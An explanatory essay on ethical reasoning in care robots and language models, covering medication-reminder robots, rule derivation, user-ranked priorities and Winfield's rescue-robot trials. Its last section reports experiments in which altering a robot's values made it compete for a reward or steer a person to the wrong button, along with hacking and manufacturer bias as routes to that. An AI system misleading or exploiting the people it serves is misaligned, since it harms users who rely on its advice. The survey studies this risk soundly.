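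A language model may also rely too heavily on famous precedents. Soffer, Sorin and colleagues tested this in *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025) by changing a decisive fact in well-known puzzles and ethics cases. In one case, religious parents refuse a blood transfusion that would save their child's life, and the usual answer is that doctors should override them. When the researchers changed the case so that the parents had already agreed to the transfusion, many of the models still recommended overriding their refusal.

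SIROCCO's second stage is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. The new case has the same characters and setting as the old one, but the fact that decided the old case has changed. Newer models have replaced the ones in that test, so its results are a poor guide to how often current models make the mistake. The method is still useful because a hospital could test a model on a few standard cases altered in the same way before relying on it.

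Bioethicists have also proposed that a language model could predict what an unconscious patient would have wanted, and so replace the well-informed relative in METHAD's form. One objection is that a model's answer about life-sustaining treatment can change with the wording of the question, and a hospital would not accept a relative as the patient's representative if their answers changed in this way. Even an accurate prediction might not be enough, because respecting a patient's autonomy may require more than guessing her preference correctly.

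Most tests of language models' moral reasoning use short scenarios in which someone has already picked out the morally relevant facts, and they score the verdict more than the reasoning. Real records are longer and less tidy. A model that does well on these tests might still miss that a resident began refusing her pill after the last dose left her confused, if only one line in her notes mentions it.

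## How does a care robot choose its next action by a principle?

Unlike a program such as MedEthEx, which gives its advice once, a care robot has to keep deciding what to do, because the right action can change while it waits. A missed dose may be harmless at eleven o'clock but do a good deal of harm by three. The Andersons therefore used their learned principles to choose a robot's next action, and to choose again whenever the situation changes.

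### EthEl, the medication reminder

The Andersons' first system of this kind was EthEl, short for "ethical elder care robot". It must decide when to remind a patient to take medication and when to notify an overseer, typically a doctor, as in GenEth's medication example. *Robot Be Good*, their 2010 article in Scientific American, describes how the robot balances the duties to prevent harm, provide the benefit of the medicine and respect the patient's autonomy. The robot violates the patient's autonomy if it reminds them too often or notifies the overseer too soon.

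The overseer first enters five facts about the medicine:

- when the patient should take it
- the greatest harm that could result from not taking it
- how long that harm would take to occur
- the greatest benefit to expect from it
- how long it would take for the patient to lose that benefit.

From these facts the robot calculates how far it is satisfying or violating each duty, and these levels change over time. It reminds the patient once reminding is preferable to not reminding under its principle. It notifies the overseer only when the patient could be harmed or lose considerable benefit.

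Anderson and Anderson, in *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, give a principle for the decision to notify, which they learned with GenEth. Preventing harm and respecting autonomy each have a scale from −1 to +1, and benefit has a scale from −2 to +2. With H, B and A for the three duties and Δ for a differential, notifying is preferable to not notifying if

- ΔH ≥ 1, or
- ΔB ≥ 3, or
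- ΔH ≥ −1 and ΔB ≥ −3 and ΔA ≥ −1.

In one example, a patient will come to some harm without the drug. Not notifying scores −1 for harm and +1 for autonomy, while notifying scores +1 for harm and −1 for autonomy. Subtracting the first pair of scores from the second gives differentials of 2 for harm and −2 for autonomy, so the robot should notify.

An invented heart drug shows how time affects the calculation. The example assumes that harm or loss grows steadily after a refusal, that the program allows fractions, and that notifying always has an autonomy differential of −2. Refusing the drug causes a maximum harm of 1, reached after four hours. After one hour, not notifying scores −0.25 for harm and notifying scores +0.25, so the difference, ΔH, is 0.5. None of the principle's three lines supports notifying, and the third supports not notifying, so the robot waits. ΔH reaches 1 after two hours.

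| Medicine | Greatest loss | Time to reach it | When the robot notifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart drug | Harm of 1 | 4 hours | After 2 hours |
| Drug that greatly improves comfort | Benefit of 2 | 8 hours | After 6 hours |
| Vitamin | Benefit of 1 | 24 hours | Never, because ΔB cannot exceed 2 |

The timing depends heavily on what the overseer enters. If the doctor thinks the harm from missing the heart drug takes eight hours to develop, the robot waits four hours instead of two.

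EthEl assumes that the patient is a competent adult, whereas MedEthEx checks whether her refusal is fully autonomous. EthEl challenges her decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm. It therefore responds in the same way to a patient who has thought carefully about refusing her heart drug and to one who is confused. This is easier to defend for a robot than for a doctor, because the robot only reports the refusal to someone who can find out the reason for it. However, the robot will report a patient every day if she keeps refusing.

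The Andersons put the principle into Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. Nao could find the patient, walk over with the medicine, talk with them and e-mail the overseer. To the Andersons' knowledge, it was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

### A robot with seven duties

A robot that works all day in a care home has to decide more than when to remind someone to take medication. The Andersons' later robot, developed with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute, chooses among six actions. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) describes how it works.

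| Action | When the robot should take it |
|---|---|
| Charge | Its battery is low |
| Remind | A medicine is due, which the robot also fetches and brings |
| Engage | The patient has not moved for a certain time |
| Warn | The patient refuses the medicine or does not respond when the robot tries to engage her, so the robot tells her that it will notify an overseer |
| Notify | The patient has not responded positively to a warning |
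| Seek task | Nothing else needs doing, so the robot returns to a position where it can look for work |

The robot describes its situation to itself with ten perceptions, each of which is true or false: low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned and ignored warning. It has seven duties, which the project's ethicist developed with GenEth:

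- honour commitments
- maintain readiness, mainly by keeping its battery charged
- minimize harm to the patient
- maximize good to the patient
- minimize non-interaction
- respect autonomy
- prevent persistent immobility.

To choose an action, the robot repeats four steps:

1. It combines its sensor data with the information people have entered, and sets each perception to true or false.
2. A decision tree converts the perceptions into a table of scores, which Liao and colleagues call an action matrix. The table shows how far each of the six actions would satisfy or violate each duty. The program learned the tree from examples that the ethicist supplied.
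3. The robot sorts the actions from best to worst, using the principle to compare them in pairs.
4. It carries out the action at the top of the list.

Sorting actions by the principle can lead the robot to help someone even when no rule forbids it to stand still, whereas a safety check only rules actions out. Anderson and Anderson consider such help an important part of ethical behaviour.

### One decision, worked through

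Suppose a dose is due, the robot has reminded the patient, and she has refused. The battery is full, and the other six perceptions are false. Liao and colleagues give these scores, where 1 means "some" and 2 means "much". All six actions score 0 for non-interaction and immobility.

| Action | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
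| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Only two of the principle's ten clauses affect the top of this list. Under clause 5, the preferred action may be at most 1 point worse on readiness and must be no worse on any other duty. Under clause 7, it must be at least 1 point better at preventing harm and no worse on immobility. It may then be up to 1 point worse on commitments, up to 2 points worse on good, and worse by any amount on readiness, non-interaction and autonomy.

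| Comparison | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Autonomy | Clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn over notify | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 5 |
| Warn over seek task | 0 | +1 | +2 | −2 | −1 | 7 |
| Warn over charge | 0 | −1 | +2 | 0 | −1 | 7 |

Warning and notifying are equally good at preventing harm, but warning respects the patient's autonomy more. Seeking a task would do more good than warning but would leave the patient at risk. Warning is still preferable under clause 7 because the difference in good is 2 points, the most the clause allows. Warning is also preferable to engaging and reminding, and no clause ranks any of these actions above warning. The complete order is warn, notify, seek task, charge, engage, remind, so the robot warns the patient.

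### How much does the principle decide?

The decision tree's scores largely determine which action is ethically preferable before the robot applies the principle. In an action matrix from *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2017), reminding scores +1 for commitments and the other five actions all score −1. One of the principle's ten clauses prefers an action that is at least 1 point better on commitments, provided that it is no worse on harm or immobility and not much worse on readiness or good. Reminding meets these conditions against each of the other actions, so the principle prefers it in every comparison.

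The progression from reminding to warning also comes from the scores. In the 2017 example, reminding scores +1 for commitments at first and −1 after the patient has refused. The change depends on a human judgement, contained in the ethicist's examples, that a second reminder at that point would no longer honour the robot's commitment. Explaining why the robot stopped reminding her therefore requires looking at the tree as well as the principle.

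The later robot can do more than EthEl, but it seems to have less information about the medicine. None of the ten perceptions records how dangerous a missed dose would be, so the robot would give the same scores to a refused vitamin as to a refused heart drug, and would threaten to call the nurse about both. Its programmers could fix this by adding a perception for serious risk, and the ethicist would then have to supply examples that use it.

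Clause 1 of the principle also gives preventing persistent immobility a surprising priority over preventing harm. Under this clause, the robot prefers any action that is at least 2 points better on immobility, however much worse it is on harm, as long as it is at most 1 point worse on commitments and at most 2 points worse on good. Suppose a resident has ignored a warning about her heart drug and has also been sitting still for a long time. If engaging her scores +1 for immobility and notifying the nurse scores −1, the robot will try to engage her, even if notifying the nurse would prevent severe harm. This priority can make sense, since a person who does not move may have collapsed, but it also applies if she is watching television. The robot may never face this conflict, depending on the scores that the tree produces.

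Liao and colleagues tackled two other weaknesses. One was that the robot could not explain its choices, although the Andersons had long cited explanation as an advantage of explicit principles. The program contained the relevant knowledge, but not in a form it could use for explanations. Liao and colleagues turned each action that satisfies at least one duty into an argument, and each preference into an attack by one argument on another. After the refused dose, there are arguments for warning, notifying, charging and seeking a task. The argument for warning attacks the one for notifying through clause 5 and the other two through clause 7, and no argument attacks it. The robot could therefore tell the patient that it has not called the nurse yet because a warning protects the patient equally well and leaves her more control.

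The other weakness was that the robot treated its perceptions as facts, so it could not detect contradictions between them. Liao and colleagues give an example in which the sensors report both a low battery and a full one, and they add rules that treat each report as an assumption. The report of a full battery normally overrides the report of a low one, but if there is evidence that the battery is faulty, the robot accepts that the charge is low. The same method might help when a camera registers the pill as swallowed but it is lying in the bedclothes, provided that another sensor gives a conflicting reading.

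### What the Andersons demonstrated

The 2010 Nao was a prototype that handled one dilemma. Anderson and Anderson also imagine a robot, EthEl, working through a whole day, which they present as a vision of the near future. In one scene, a resident who is busy talking puts off taking a medicine meant to keep him comfortable. EthEl accepts this and goes to fetch a book for someone else. Later it reminds him again, because a doctor has indicated that he will soon be in a lot of pain. When he ignores the reminder, EthEl explains the problem to him and then finds a nurse.

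*A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) describes versions of the system in a simulated robot and a real one. According to their 2017 slides, an ethical program selects the real robot's actions, and two other programs, Playful and the Nao's own software, connect that program to the sensors and motors. The ethical program can choose an action about ten times a second, so the robot can change its behaviour soon after the situation changes.

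These demonstrations are good evidence that a robot can use a learned principle to choose among actions while it is running. None of the Andersons' accounts describes a trial with older people, so they provide no evidence about whether residents would take more of their medicine, find the warnings insulting or learn to ignore the robot. The projects that Machine Ethics lists from 2018 onward concern explanation, public opinion in policy decisions and computational ethics, and do not include another care robot.

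### Rules with exceptions

Conflicts can also be settled before a robot starts work. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) describes a process for turning broad principles into specific rules, called SLEEC rules because they draw on social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms. Its main example is a robot, still under development, that helps people to dress.

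A principle such as dignity has different implications in each of the five areas. Townsend and colleagues suggest that a care robot might address a user as "Dr" or "Rabbi" if she prefers it, keep her personal information confidential, let her make her own tea, leave doors open so that she can move about, and help her to put on religious clothing. Their process has five stages:

1. Identify the principles that apply.
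2. Connect them to things that the robot can do, and write preliminary rules.
3. Identify social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural concerns.
4. Look for conflicts between these concerns and resolve them where possible.
5. Assess the effects of the rules and refine them by adding exceptions.

The finished rules are defeasible, meaning that a new fact can override them. For the pill, a preliminary rule might be "When a dose is due, remind the resident." Someone points out that she may not want visitors to hear about her medicines, so the rule gains the exception "unless she has visitors, in which case wait." A nurse then objects that some drugs cannot be delayed, so that exception gains another, "unless a delay would be dangerous, in which case ask to speak to her alone." Ordinary logic handles such rules badly because adding a fact never removes a conclusion. Townsend and colleagues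 use a non-monotonic logic, which lets the robot withdraw "remind her now" when it learns that her daughter is in the room.

A nurse, a resident or a lawyer can read a rule like this and object to it without learning what a clause with seven minimums means. The rule also needs no scores. But people must think of every important exception in advance, and the rule doesn't cover, for example, what the robot should do if the resident is on the telephone. With the Andersons' principle, the robot can compare actions in any situation it can score, although the priority the principle gives to immobility suggests that some of those comparisons will be poor.

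Townsend and colleagues involve the people affected throughout the process, but they do not expect discussion to resolve every conflict. It may reveal deeper disagreement than anyone had supposed, and they think people may have to live with some moral conflicts. They want empathy in the designers, who need to be sensitive to whether things are going well or badly for the person being dressed, and do not try to build it into the robot. Their paper is a proof of concept that sets aside many questions of feasibility, so it gives more support to the claim that people can derive rules this way than to any claim about how well a robot would follow them.

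### Letting users rank their own priorities

In both of these methods, experts or designers decide which concern matters more. Reichert, Memon and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots*, let users decide, within legal limits. They designed the framework for service robots in public places such as shopping centres, but a care robot faces the same problem when two residents want it at once.

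Each user ranks a list of "dispositions" from 1 to 5. A disposition is a kind of person the robot should give precedence to. In the main example, Alice has a small child with her and urgently needs a toilet. The robot is guiding her there when Bob, who is elderly, asks it to take him to the pharmacy.

| Give precedence to | Alice's rank | Bob's rank |
|---|---|---|
| People with a small child | 4 | 5 |
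| Elderly people | 2 | 4 |
| Disabled people | 2 | 3 |
| People in urgency | 3 | 3 |
| People with health conditions | 5 | 3 |
| People with crowd anxiety | 3 | 1 |

The robot acts for both users in an internal negotiation, revealing one fact about a user at a time. It evaluates each fact by the other user's ranks:

1. Bob is interrupting, so the robot starts with his case and reveals that he is elderly. Alice ranks this at 2. Her own situation, with a child and an urgent need, is worth 4 + 3 = 7 by her ranks, so her side rejects the offer.
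2. The robot then reveals that Alice has a small child. Bob ranks this at 5 and his own age at 4, so his side accepts.

Alice keeps the robot, and Bob's own priorities support that result. He does not learn why he has to wait, because the robot does not share either user's information with the other. If neither side accepts an offer, the robot uses a default rule such as first come, first served. Emergencies can override the negotiation.

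Reichert and colleagues tested the framework with ten fictional users. Either member of each of the 45 possible pairs could be the one who interrupts, which gave 90 cases. They worked out the expected result of each case by hand, then ran the program with a simulated robot standing in front of two rooms, one for each request. The program gave the expected result in every case. In separate tests with up to 100 dispositions per user, a decision took about 1.0 to 1.6 seconds, including about one second of preparation.

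The perfect score shows only that the program carries out its procedure correctly, not that the procedure is fair, because the researchers derived the expected results from the same invented profiles. No real person ranked anything or had to wait. Reichert and colleagues propose user studies as the next step, partly to find out whether people still like their stated preferences once a robot acts on them.

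Adding ranks together can also let several lower-ranked needs outweigh the highest-ranked one. Alice gives health conditions her highest rank, 5. But by her ranks, an elderly disabled person with crowd anxiety scores 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 and would take precedence over someone who is ill. Fixed weights have the same problem, except that here users choose the weights. Users also have a reason to exaggerate their needs. The robot can verify some claims, for example by scanning a boarding pass, but the framework otherwise relies on people to cooperate.

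A care home robot would also need a record of past interactions, which the framework lacks. In Scientific American, the Andersons imagine two residents who both want the television remote. The robot gives it to one and explains to the other that she watched her favourite programme the day before. The self-negotiating robot deletes personal data when an interaction ends, which protects privacy but would leave it with no record of whose turn it was.

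### Does a care robot need ethics or safe design?

Some critics think designers should make care robots safe and leave ethical reasoning to people. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins made a similar case in 2018, and *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects replies from eight authors, including the Andersons. The 2018 critique distinguishes being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. Its example is Corti, a system that advises a person on the risk that a telephone caller is having a heart attack. A life may depend on the advice, but the person makes the decision. A care robot could likewise work among vulnerable people without making any decisions that require ethical reasoning.

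Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, examined robots that researchers had built. She credited the Andersons with making their method work on a real robot, but found its scope disappointingly limited because it could decide only whether to insist that a patient take her medicine. She also objected that researchers often call behaviour "ethical" when it has more to do with safety. She saw some value in continuing the research, but thought it more responsible to keep robots out of situations that demand moral competence and an understanding of the people involved.

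The Andersons reply that developers are already building autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically, and that an action can matter ethically even when no lives are at stake. In their view, even staying switched on has an ethical side, because it uses energy and shortens the machine's life. On a care robot's ordinary rounds, charging the battery competes with visiting residents, and giving a reminder competes with a conversation the resident is enjoying. In Poulsen and colleagues, Fabio Fossa adds that automating a task that requires moral judgement from a person gives the machine a moral role.

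The two sides partly agree. The Andersons do not want machines to make decisions where the ethics is in dispute, and they want designers and builders to take the blame for anything a machine does wrong. Alan Winfield, who builds ethical robots himself, says in the same paper that he is sceptical about using them in the real world. The two sides still disagree about whether everyday care requires a robot to reason about ethics while it works.

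For EthEl, the critics have a strong case. The calculation for the three medicines produces a timetable: notify after two hours, after six hours or never. A designer could check those times with a doctor and install an ordinary timer, which would be simpler to test. The later robot's choice depends on ten true-or-false perceptions, which allow at most 1,024 combinations, many of them impossible. In principle, a table with an action for each combination would make the robot behave in exactly the same way.

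But somebody has to fill in the table. The two-hour wait is a compromise between a resident's health and her right to be left alone. A shorter wait would be safer, so two hours is not a safety limit like a maximum motor temperature, and calling it safe design hides the compromise. The Andersons are right about this, and their method also records which duties the designers considered and which cases they had in mind. If a home decides that residents deserve more privacy, it can add a case and rerun the learning to get a new principle, whereas the owner of a plain table would have to reconsider every entry.

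Sharkey's point about understanding people is harder to answer. The perception "no interaction" does not distinguish a resident who is asleep from one who is offended or has had a stroke. A nurse would look at the resident's face and act differently in each case. If the robot lacks that information, no principle can make up for it, even with more duties added. The Andersons' robot limits the damage because its most drastic action is to notify a person. A robot that could withhold a meal or lock a door would need to understand much more, and the case for leaving those decisions to the staff is very strong.

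## What happened when robots were tested on preventing harm to others?

The Andersons' care robots depend on people to estimate the consequences of an action, such as how soon a missed dose does harm. This would not work for a resident walking towards an open stairwell, because the outcome depends on the positions and speeds of both her and the robot. In trials from 2014 onwards, Alan Winfield and his colleagues at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory used robots that predict such outcomes themselves by simulation.

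### Arkin's ethical governor

The roboticist Ron Arkin had earlier proposed an "ethical governor" for armed military robots, which also checks actions in advance. As Sharkey describes it, the rest of the robot's program proposes an action, and the governor allows it only if it conforms to the laws of war and the rules of engagement call for it. The governor then compares the expected damage to bystanders with a table of how much the military will accept for a target of that importance.

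Arkin tested the governor in simulated missions. Sharkey reports two objections by another critic, Matthias. The first is that a program would have to know people's intentions to apply one rule of engagement from Kosovo, which allowed force against a person about to endanger someone's life. The second is that the military could override the governor, so Matthias thought "ethical advisor" would be a more accurate name.

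The governor only rules actions out, so it cannot make a robot help anyone. Bremner, Dennis and colleagues therefore argue in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* that the ethical part of a robot's program must be able to suggest actions of its own.

### How the consequence engine works

Winfield's simulating component is called a consequence engine. Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, describe a cycle that the robot repeats every half second:

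1. A tracking system reports where the robot and everyone near it are and which way they are heading. The engine copies this into a simulator.
2. The engine lists the robot's possible next actions.
3. For each action, it simulates the next ten seconds, with the robot carrying out the action and the others continuing as they were.
4. It scores each outcome for danger, separately for the robot and for each of the others.
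5. A set of rules compares the scores and passes the result to the robot's ordinary controller, which selects the action.

The engine runs alongside the controller, and the robot can still work with the engine switched off. In Robohub's *on internal models consequence engines and popperian creatures*, Winfield says that the engine only rules out actions. If it rules out every action except one, this in effect instructs the robot to take the remaining action.

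Winfield and colleagues illustrate the decision rule with a robot and a person, both near a hole in the ground. They score danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) and give a slow collision a 4.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person | Predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall into the hole |
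| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 | The robot bumps into the person before she reaches the hole |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | The person falls into the hole |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses among the actions that are safe for itself. Otherwise, it chooses the action that is least dangerous for the person. Her danger scores here are 10, 10, 4 and 10, so the robot takes the action that scores 4 and moves ahead and to the right. If she were nowhere near the hole, every action would score 0 for her, and the robot could go left or stand still.

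Adding the two columns, as JEREMY might, would also favor going right, because its total is 8 and the next lowest is 10. But if the collision damaged the robot more seriously, raising that score to 7, the total for going right would be 11. A program that added the scores would then let the person fall, whereas Winfield's rule would still save her.

The rule gives the person absolute priority, so the robot would have to go into the hole even if that reduced her danger only slightly, say from 4 to 3. Bremner and colleagues later avoided this odd result by ignoring small differences in her danger.

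### The 2014 trials

Winfield and colleagues tested the consequence engine on e-pucks, which are small wheeled robots. One robot, the rescuer, ran the engine, and one or two others stood in for people. The arena measured 2.2 by 1.8 metres and contained a virtual hole 60 centimetres square. The rescuer's program included the hole's location. The stand-ins drove straight ahead, avoiding obstacles, but could not detect the hole.

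The simulator ran on a laptop at about 600 times real speed, so in half a second it could simulate 300 seconds, or 30 actions of ten seconds each. The researchers therefore laid a grid of 6 by 5 points over the area around the hole and the goal, and treated driving to each point as a possible action. The scoring was also more elaborate than in the example and used two formulas. One favoured points near the rescuer's goal. The other was stronger and favoured points near a stand-in when the simulation showed it heading for the hole.

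| Trial | Number of runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuer alone | Not stated | It avoided the hole every time |
| One stand-in | Not stated | The rescuer saved it every time |
| Two stand-ins | 33 | It saved at least one in about 58% of runs, and both in 9% |

In a rescue, the rescuer left its route and drove in front of the stand-in. The stand-in's own obstacle avoidance then turned it away from the hole, and the rescuer went back to its route and reached its goal.

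The percentages for two stand-ins correspond to 3 runs in which the rescuer saved both, 16 in which it saved one and 14 in which it saved neither. Both stand-ins started at the same distance from the hole and headed straight for it, so the engine had no basis for choosing between them. In some runs, the rescuer tried to go to both and reached neither in time. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, calls one of these failures "really great dithering".

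The engine's lack of memory probably made the dithering worse. It starts afresh every half second, so a slight shift in the scores can make the rescuer change direction after it has begun to move towards one stand-in. With only one stand-in, starting afresh helps, because the engine wrongly assumes that the stand-in will travel in a perfectly straight line, and each new simulation corrects the error.

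Winfield and colleagues were surprised that the rescuer saved anyone, and they attribute it to chance. The robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so the engine sometimes detected danger to one stand-in slightly before the other, and the rescuer set off towards it. If time remained, it could save the other one too.

A rule for breaking ties would have prevented many of the failures. The researchers left it out because they thought it should be chosen on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is right for a rule that prefers, for example, a child to an adult. But a random choice favours nobody, and hardly anyone would think it better to lose both people than to choose one at random. The robot would have to choose once and keep to the result, since choosing again every half second would bring back the dithering.

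Press reports discussed whether the robot was ethical. Sharkey points out that its apparent hesitation came only from how its makers had programmed it. Winfield did not claim that an ethicist would accept the robot as ethical in any formal sense. In Robohub, he quotes the philosopher Rebecca Reilly-Cooper, who thought that it could attend to one kind of moral consideration, consequences. This is a much weaker claim than saying that it can choose the right action all things considered.

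### Humanoid robots that also take orders

The e-pucks had to rank only two things, the stand-in's safety and the rescuer's own. *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2017) added a third, obedience to human orders. It ranked them by the three laws that the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov gave his robots. A robot must not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. It must obey human orders, unless this conflicts with the first law. It must protect itself, unless this conflicts with either of the other laws. Vanderelst and Winfield used these laws because they needed a clear ranking to test, though they did not think them suitable for real robots.

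The researchers used two Nao robots, each about 60 centimetres tall, in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. One stood in for a human and the other was the rescuer. Two small tables marked places to walk to, and the researchers designated one as dangerous. The stand-in could say "Go to location A" or "Go to location B", and the rescuer recognised the order using speech software. Both robots stopped if they came within half a metre of each other.

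About once a second, the rescuer's program used the direction the stand-in was facing to infer which table it was heading for. The program then considered sending the rescuer to either table or to one of three points on the stand-in's expected path, leaving out any point the rescuer could not reach first. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) contrasts this small sample with the 2014 engine's search of a whole grid. Sampling saves time, but the robot can miss a rescue that is not among its five options.

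An earlier version of the paper has a simpler scoring rule, which makes the ranking easy to follow. In Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *An architecture for ethical robots*, each robot's safety depends on its predicted final distance from the dangerous table, d, in metres:

safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25)))

This gives 0.08 at the table, 0.50 at a quarter of a metre, 0.92 at half a metre and 1.00 at a metre. A human counts as safe above 0.75, or at least 36 centimetres from the table. If the human is safe and has given no order, an action's score is the human's safety plus the robot's. Otherwise, it is the human's safety alone. The program overrides what the robot is doing only if the scores of the best and worst actions differ by more than 0.2.

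The scores below come from applying this rule to the four experiments, assuming that an interception stops the human a metre from the dangerous table and the robot half a metre from it.

| Experiment | Situation | Scores | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Self-preservation | The robot is heading for the dangerous table, and the human stands still | Dangerous table 1.08, safe table 2.00 | It went to the safe table |
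| 2. Obedience | The same, but the human has ordered it to the dangerous table | Both 1.00 | It went to the dangerous table |
| 3. Human safety | The human is walking to the dangerous table, and the robot to the safe one | Carry on 0.08, intercept 1.92 | It stopped the human, then went on |
| 4. Safety against obedience | The same, but the human has ordered the robot to the safe table | Carry on 0.08, intercept 1.00 | It stopped the human, then obeyed |

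In the second experiment, the robot obeyed because the program left the robot's own safety out of the score when there was an order. The human was safe either way, so the scores were equal and the program did not override the order. The 2017 version changed this by giving the robot credit for following an order and a penalty for ignoring one, unless the human would come to harm.

Vanderelst and Winfield show five trials of each experiment, and the robot behaved as the ranking requires. They used the same code and changed only the robots' starting goals, the order given and which table was dangerous. This is good evidence that the robot's behaviour came from the ranking and not from a separate script for each scene. The 2016 version includes a control for the fourth experiment, in which the human's destination was safe and the robot's was dangerous. The robot walked into danger as ordered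 and did not intercept the human, so it disobeyed only when someone needed protection.

The ranking is hard to accept for a care home. It puts obedience above the robot's own safety, so any visitor could order the robot down the stairs. A more serious problem is that the ranking ignores a person's right to take risks. Suppose a resident knows that the garden path is icy and wants to walk on it anyway. MedEthEx would accept her decision if it was fully autonomous, even if it would seriously harm her health. A robot that follows Asimov's laws would block her way and ignore her order to move. Bremner and colleagues used Asimov's laws for their demonstration, but they acknowledge that free will, privacy and dignity matter too, especially in homes and health care.

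### Explicit priorities and a record of decisions

Bremner and colleagues repeated the Nao experiments with a program that compares actions one concern at a time instead of combining the concerns into a score. It first compares how close each action would leave the human to danger. If two actions would both leave the human at least 1.5 metres from the dangerous object, it compares how well they carry out an order, and then how close they bring the robot to danger. The robot would therefore not sacrifice itself to move someone from two metres away to three.

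Two further rules deal with the practical difficulties of using walking robots. If the human is still far from danger, the robot prefers an interception point where it will arrive early, in case its prediction is wrong. If the human is close, it prefers a shorter walk, because a Nao may fall over on the way.

The program records the robots' positions, the actions it considered and their scores, and the rule it applied. Winfield's 2014 robot could not justify its choices afterwards, but an investigator could use this record to find out why a robot blocked somebody's path. In *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), robots with a consequence engine describe aloud an action that they have simulated but not carried out, and a second robot runs the "story" in its own simulator. A care robot could perhaps use the same method to tell a resident what it had expected to happen if it did not stop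 her.

Bremner and colleagues describe a single trial of each experiment, which they call representative of several. This suits their aim of showing how the record explains a decision, but it doesn't provide a failure rate. They also used formal verification to check the decision program.

### From the arena to the care home

In all of these trials, other equipment did much of the sensing and computing that a robot in a care home would have to do for itself. Cameras around the arena tracked every robot by the reflective markers it wore, and separate computers ran much of the software. The 2014 robot could not respond to any change in its surroundings, such as a new obstacle, because the researchers had programmed the map in advance. In an undated interview with Elektor, Winfield called accurate sensing a hard problem and said a practical ethical robot was still a long way off. Homes remain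 difficult for robots, and an article Robohub listed in October 2026 reported that no robot system could yet reliably do a whole load of laundry.

Computing speed is the easier problem. A simulator ten times as fast as the one from 2014 could simulate 300 actions every half second instead of 30, but it would still need to predict what a person will do. The trials made this unusually simple. The stand-ins walked or drove in straight lines, did not know about the danger and always stopped or turned when a robot got in their way. A real resident might change her mind, step round the robot or trip over it. The stand-ins were also slow. The Nao that stood in for a human walked at about 3 centimetres a second and its rescuer at 8, while a person easily walks a metre a second.

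That last possibility affects the ethics as well as the engineering. In the example with the hole, a collision scores 4 because it is unlikely to do serious harm. But a collision could break the hip of a frail woman of ninety, and a robot that underestimated this risk would injure people to save them from lesser dangers. Nobody in the trials was at risk of such an injury, so the trials provide no evidence about whether the rescues would do more good than harm.

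The researchers marked a hole or a table as dangerous and the program measured the distance to it, so the robots also did not have to recognise harm. Sharkey asks how a robot could do so at all. She notes that Asimov's laws seem to be about immediate physical injury, while a robot's actions can also cause distress or damage that appears much later. A robot that repeatedly blocks a resident from leaving her room may keep her physically safe but make her very unhappy, and the distance formula would still give it the highest score.

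In 2016, Vanderelst and Winfield set two conditions for using their design outside the laboratory. The robot must be able to predict an action's outcome accurately enough, and it must be possible to calculate from that predicted outcome how desirable the action is. They thought the Andersons' medication reminder met both conditions, with a health worker or a database supplying the estimates of harm and lost benefit.

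This example is less encouraging than it seems, because a robot that gets its estimates from a health worker doesn't need to simulate anything. EthEl already did much the same with a simple calculation. Simulation would be useful if it could predict how the resident would react to a fourth reminder, but the robot would then need a model of her moods and reasons, not just her position. Vanderelst and Winfield say that building a good enough model of the human is probably the hardest part of the design. They expect a limited model to be enough for a limited job, and they cite a robot shopping assistant that predicts when to approach a customer.

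The trials support the fairly narrow conclusion that a robot can simulate the results of its actions while moving and use those predictions to protect someone else at some risk to itself, if it already has information about what is dangerous and the other party moves predictably. Testing this on real machines was worthwhile because a program that works in a perfect simulation might have failed when robots started late or veered off course, although these imperfections helped in the trial with two stand-ins.

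### When the values change

A robot that understood people better could help them in more situations, but it could also do them more harm. Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) demonstrated this in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* with a guessing game for two Nao robots. One robot stood in for a human and had to choose between two buttons without knowing which would bring a reward. The other, its assistant, knew the right button and pointed to it when the "human" headed for the wrong one. Otherwise, the assistant did nothing.

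The researchers then made small changes to only the part of the program that assigns values to outcomes. One change made the assistant competitive, and it tried to get the reward for itself. Another made it aggressive, and it directed the human to the wrong button. Vanderelst and Winfield say this is hardly surprising, since helping and harming someone both require predicting what that person will do. The game shows only that such changes are possible, and it assumes that the human always follows the robot's advice.

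Vanderelst and Winfield describe three ways this could happen outside a laboratory. A manufacturer could build in a subtle bias to exploit its customers. A user or technician could choose bad settings, by mistake or on purpose. Hackers could change the values of many machines at once, which they consider the most serious risk, particularly for driverless cars. They conclude that the danger casts serious doubt on whether safety-critical robots should be built to make ethical decisions at all.

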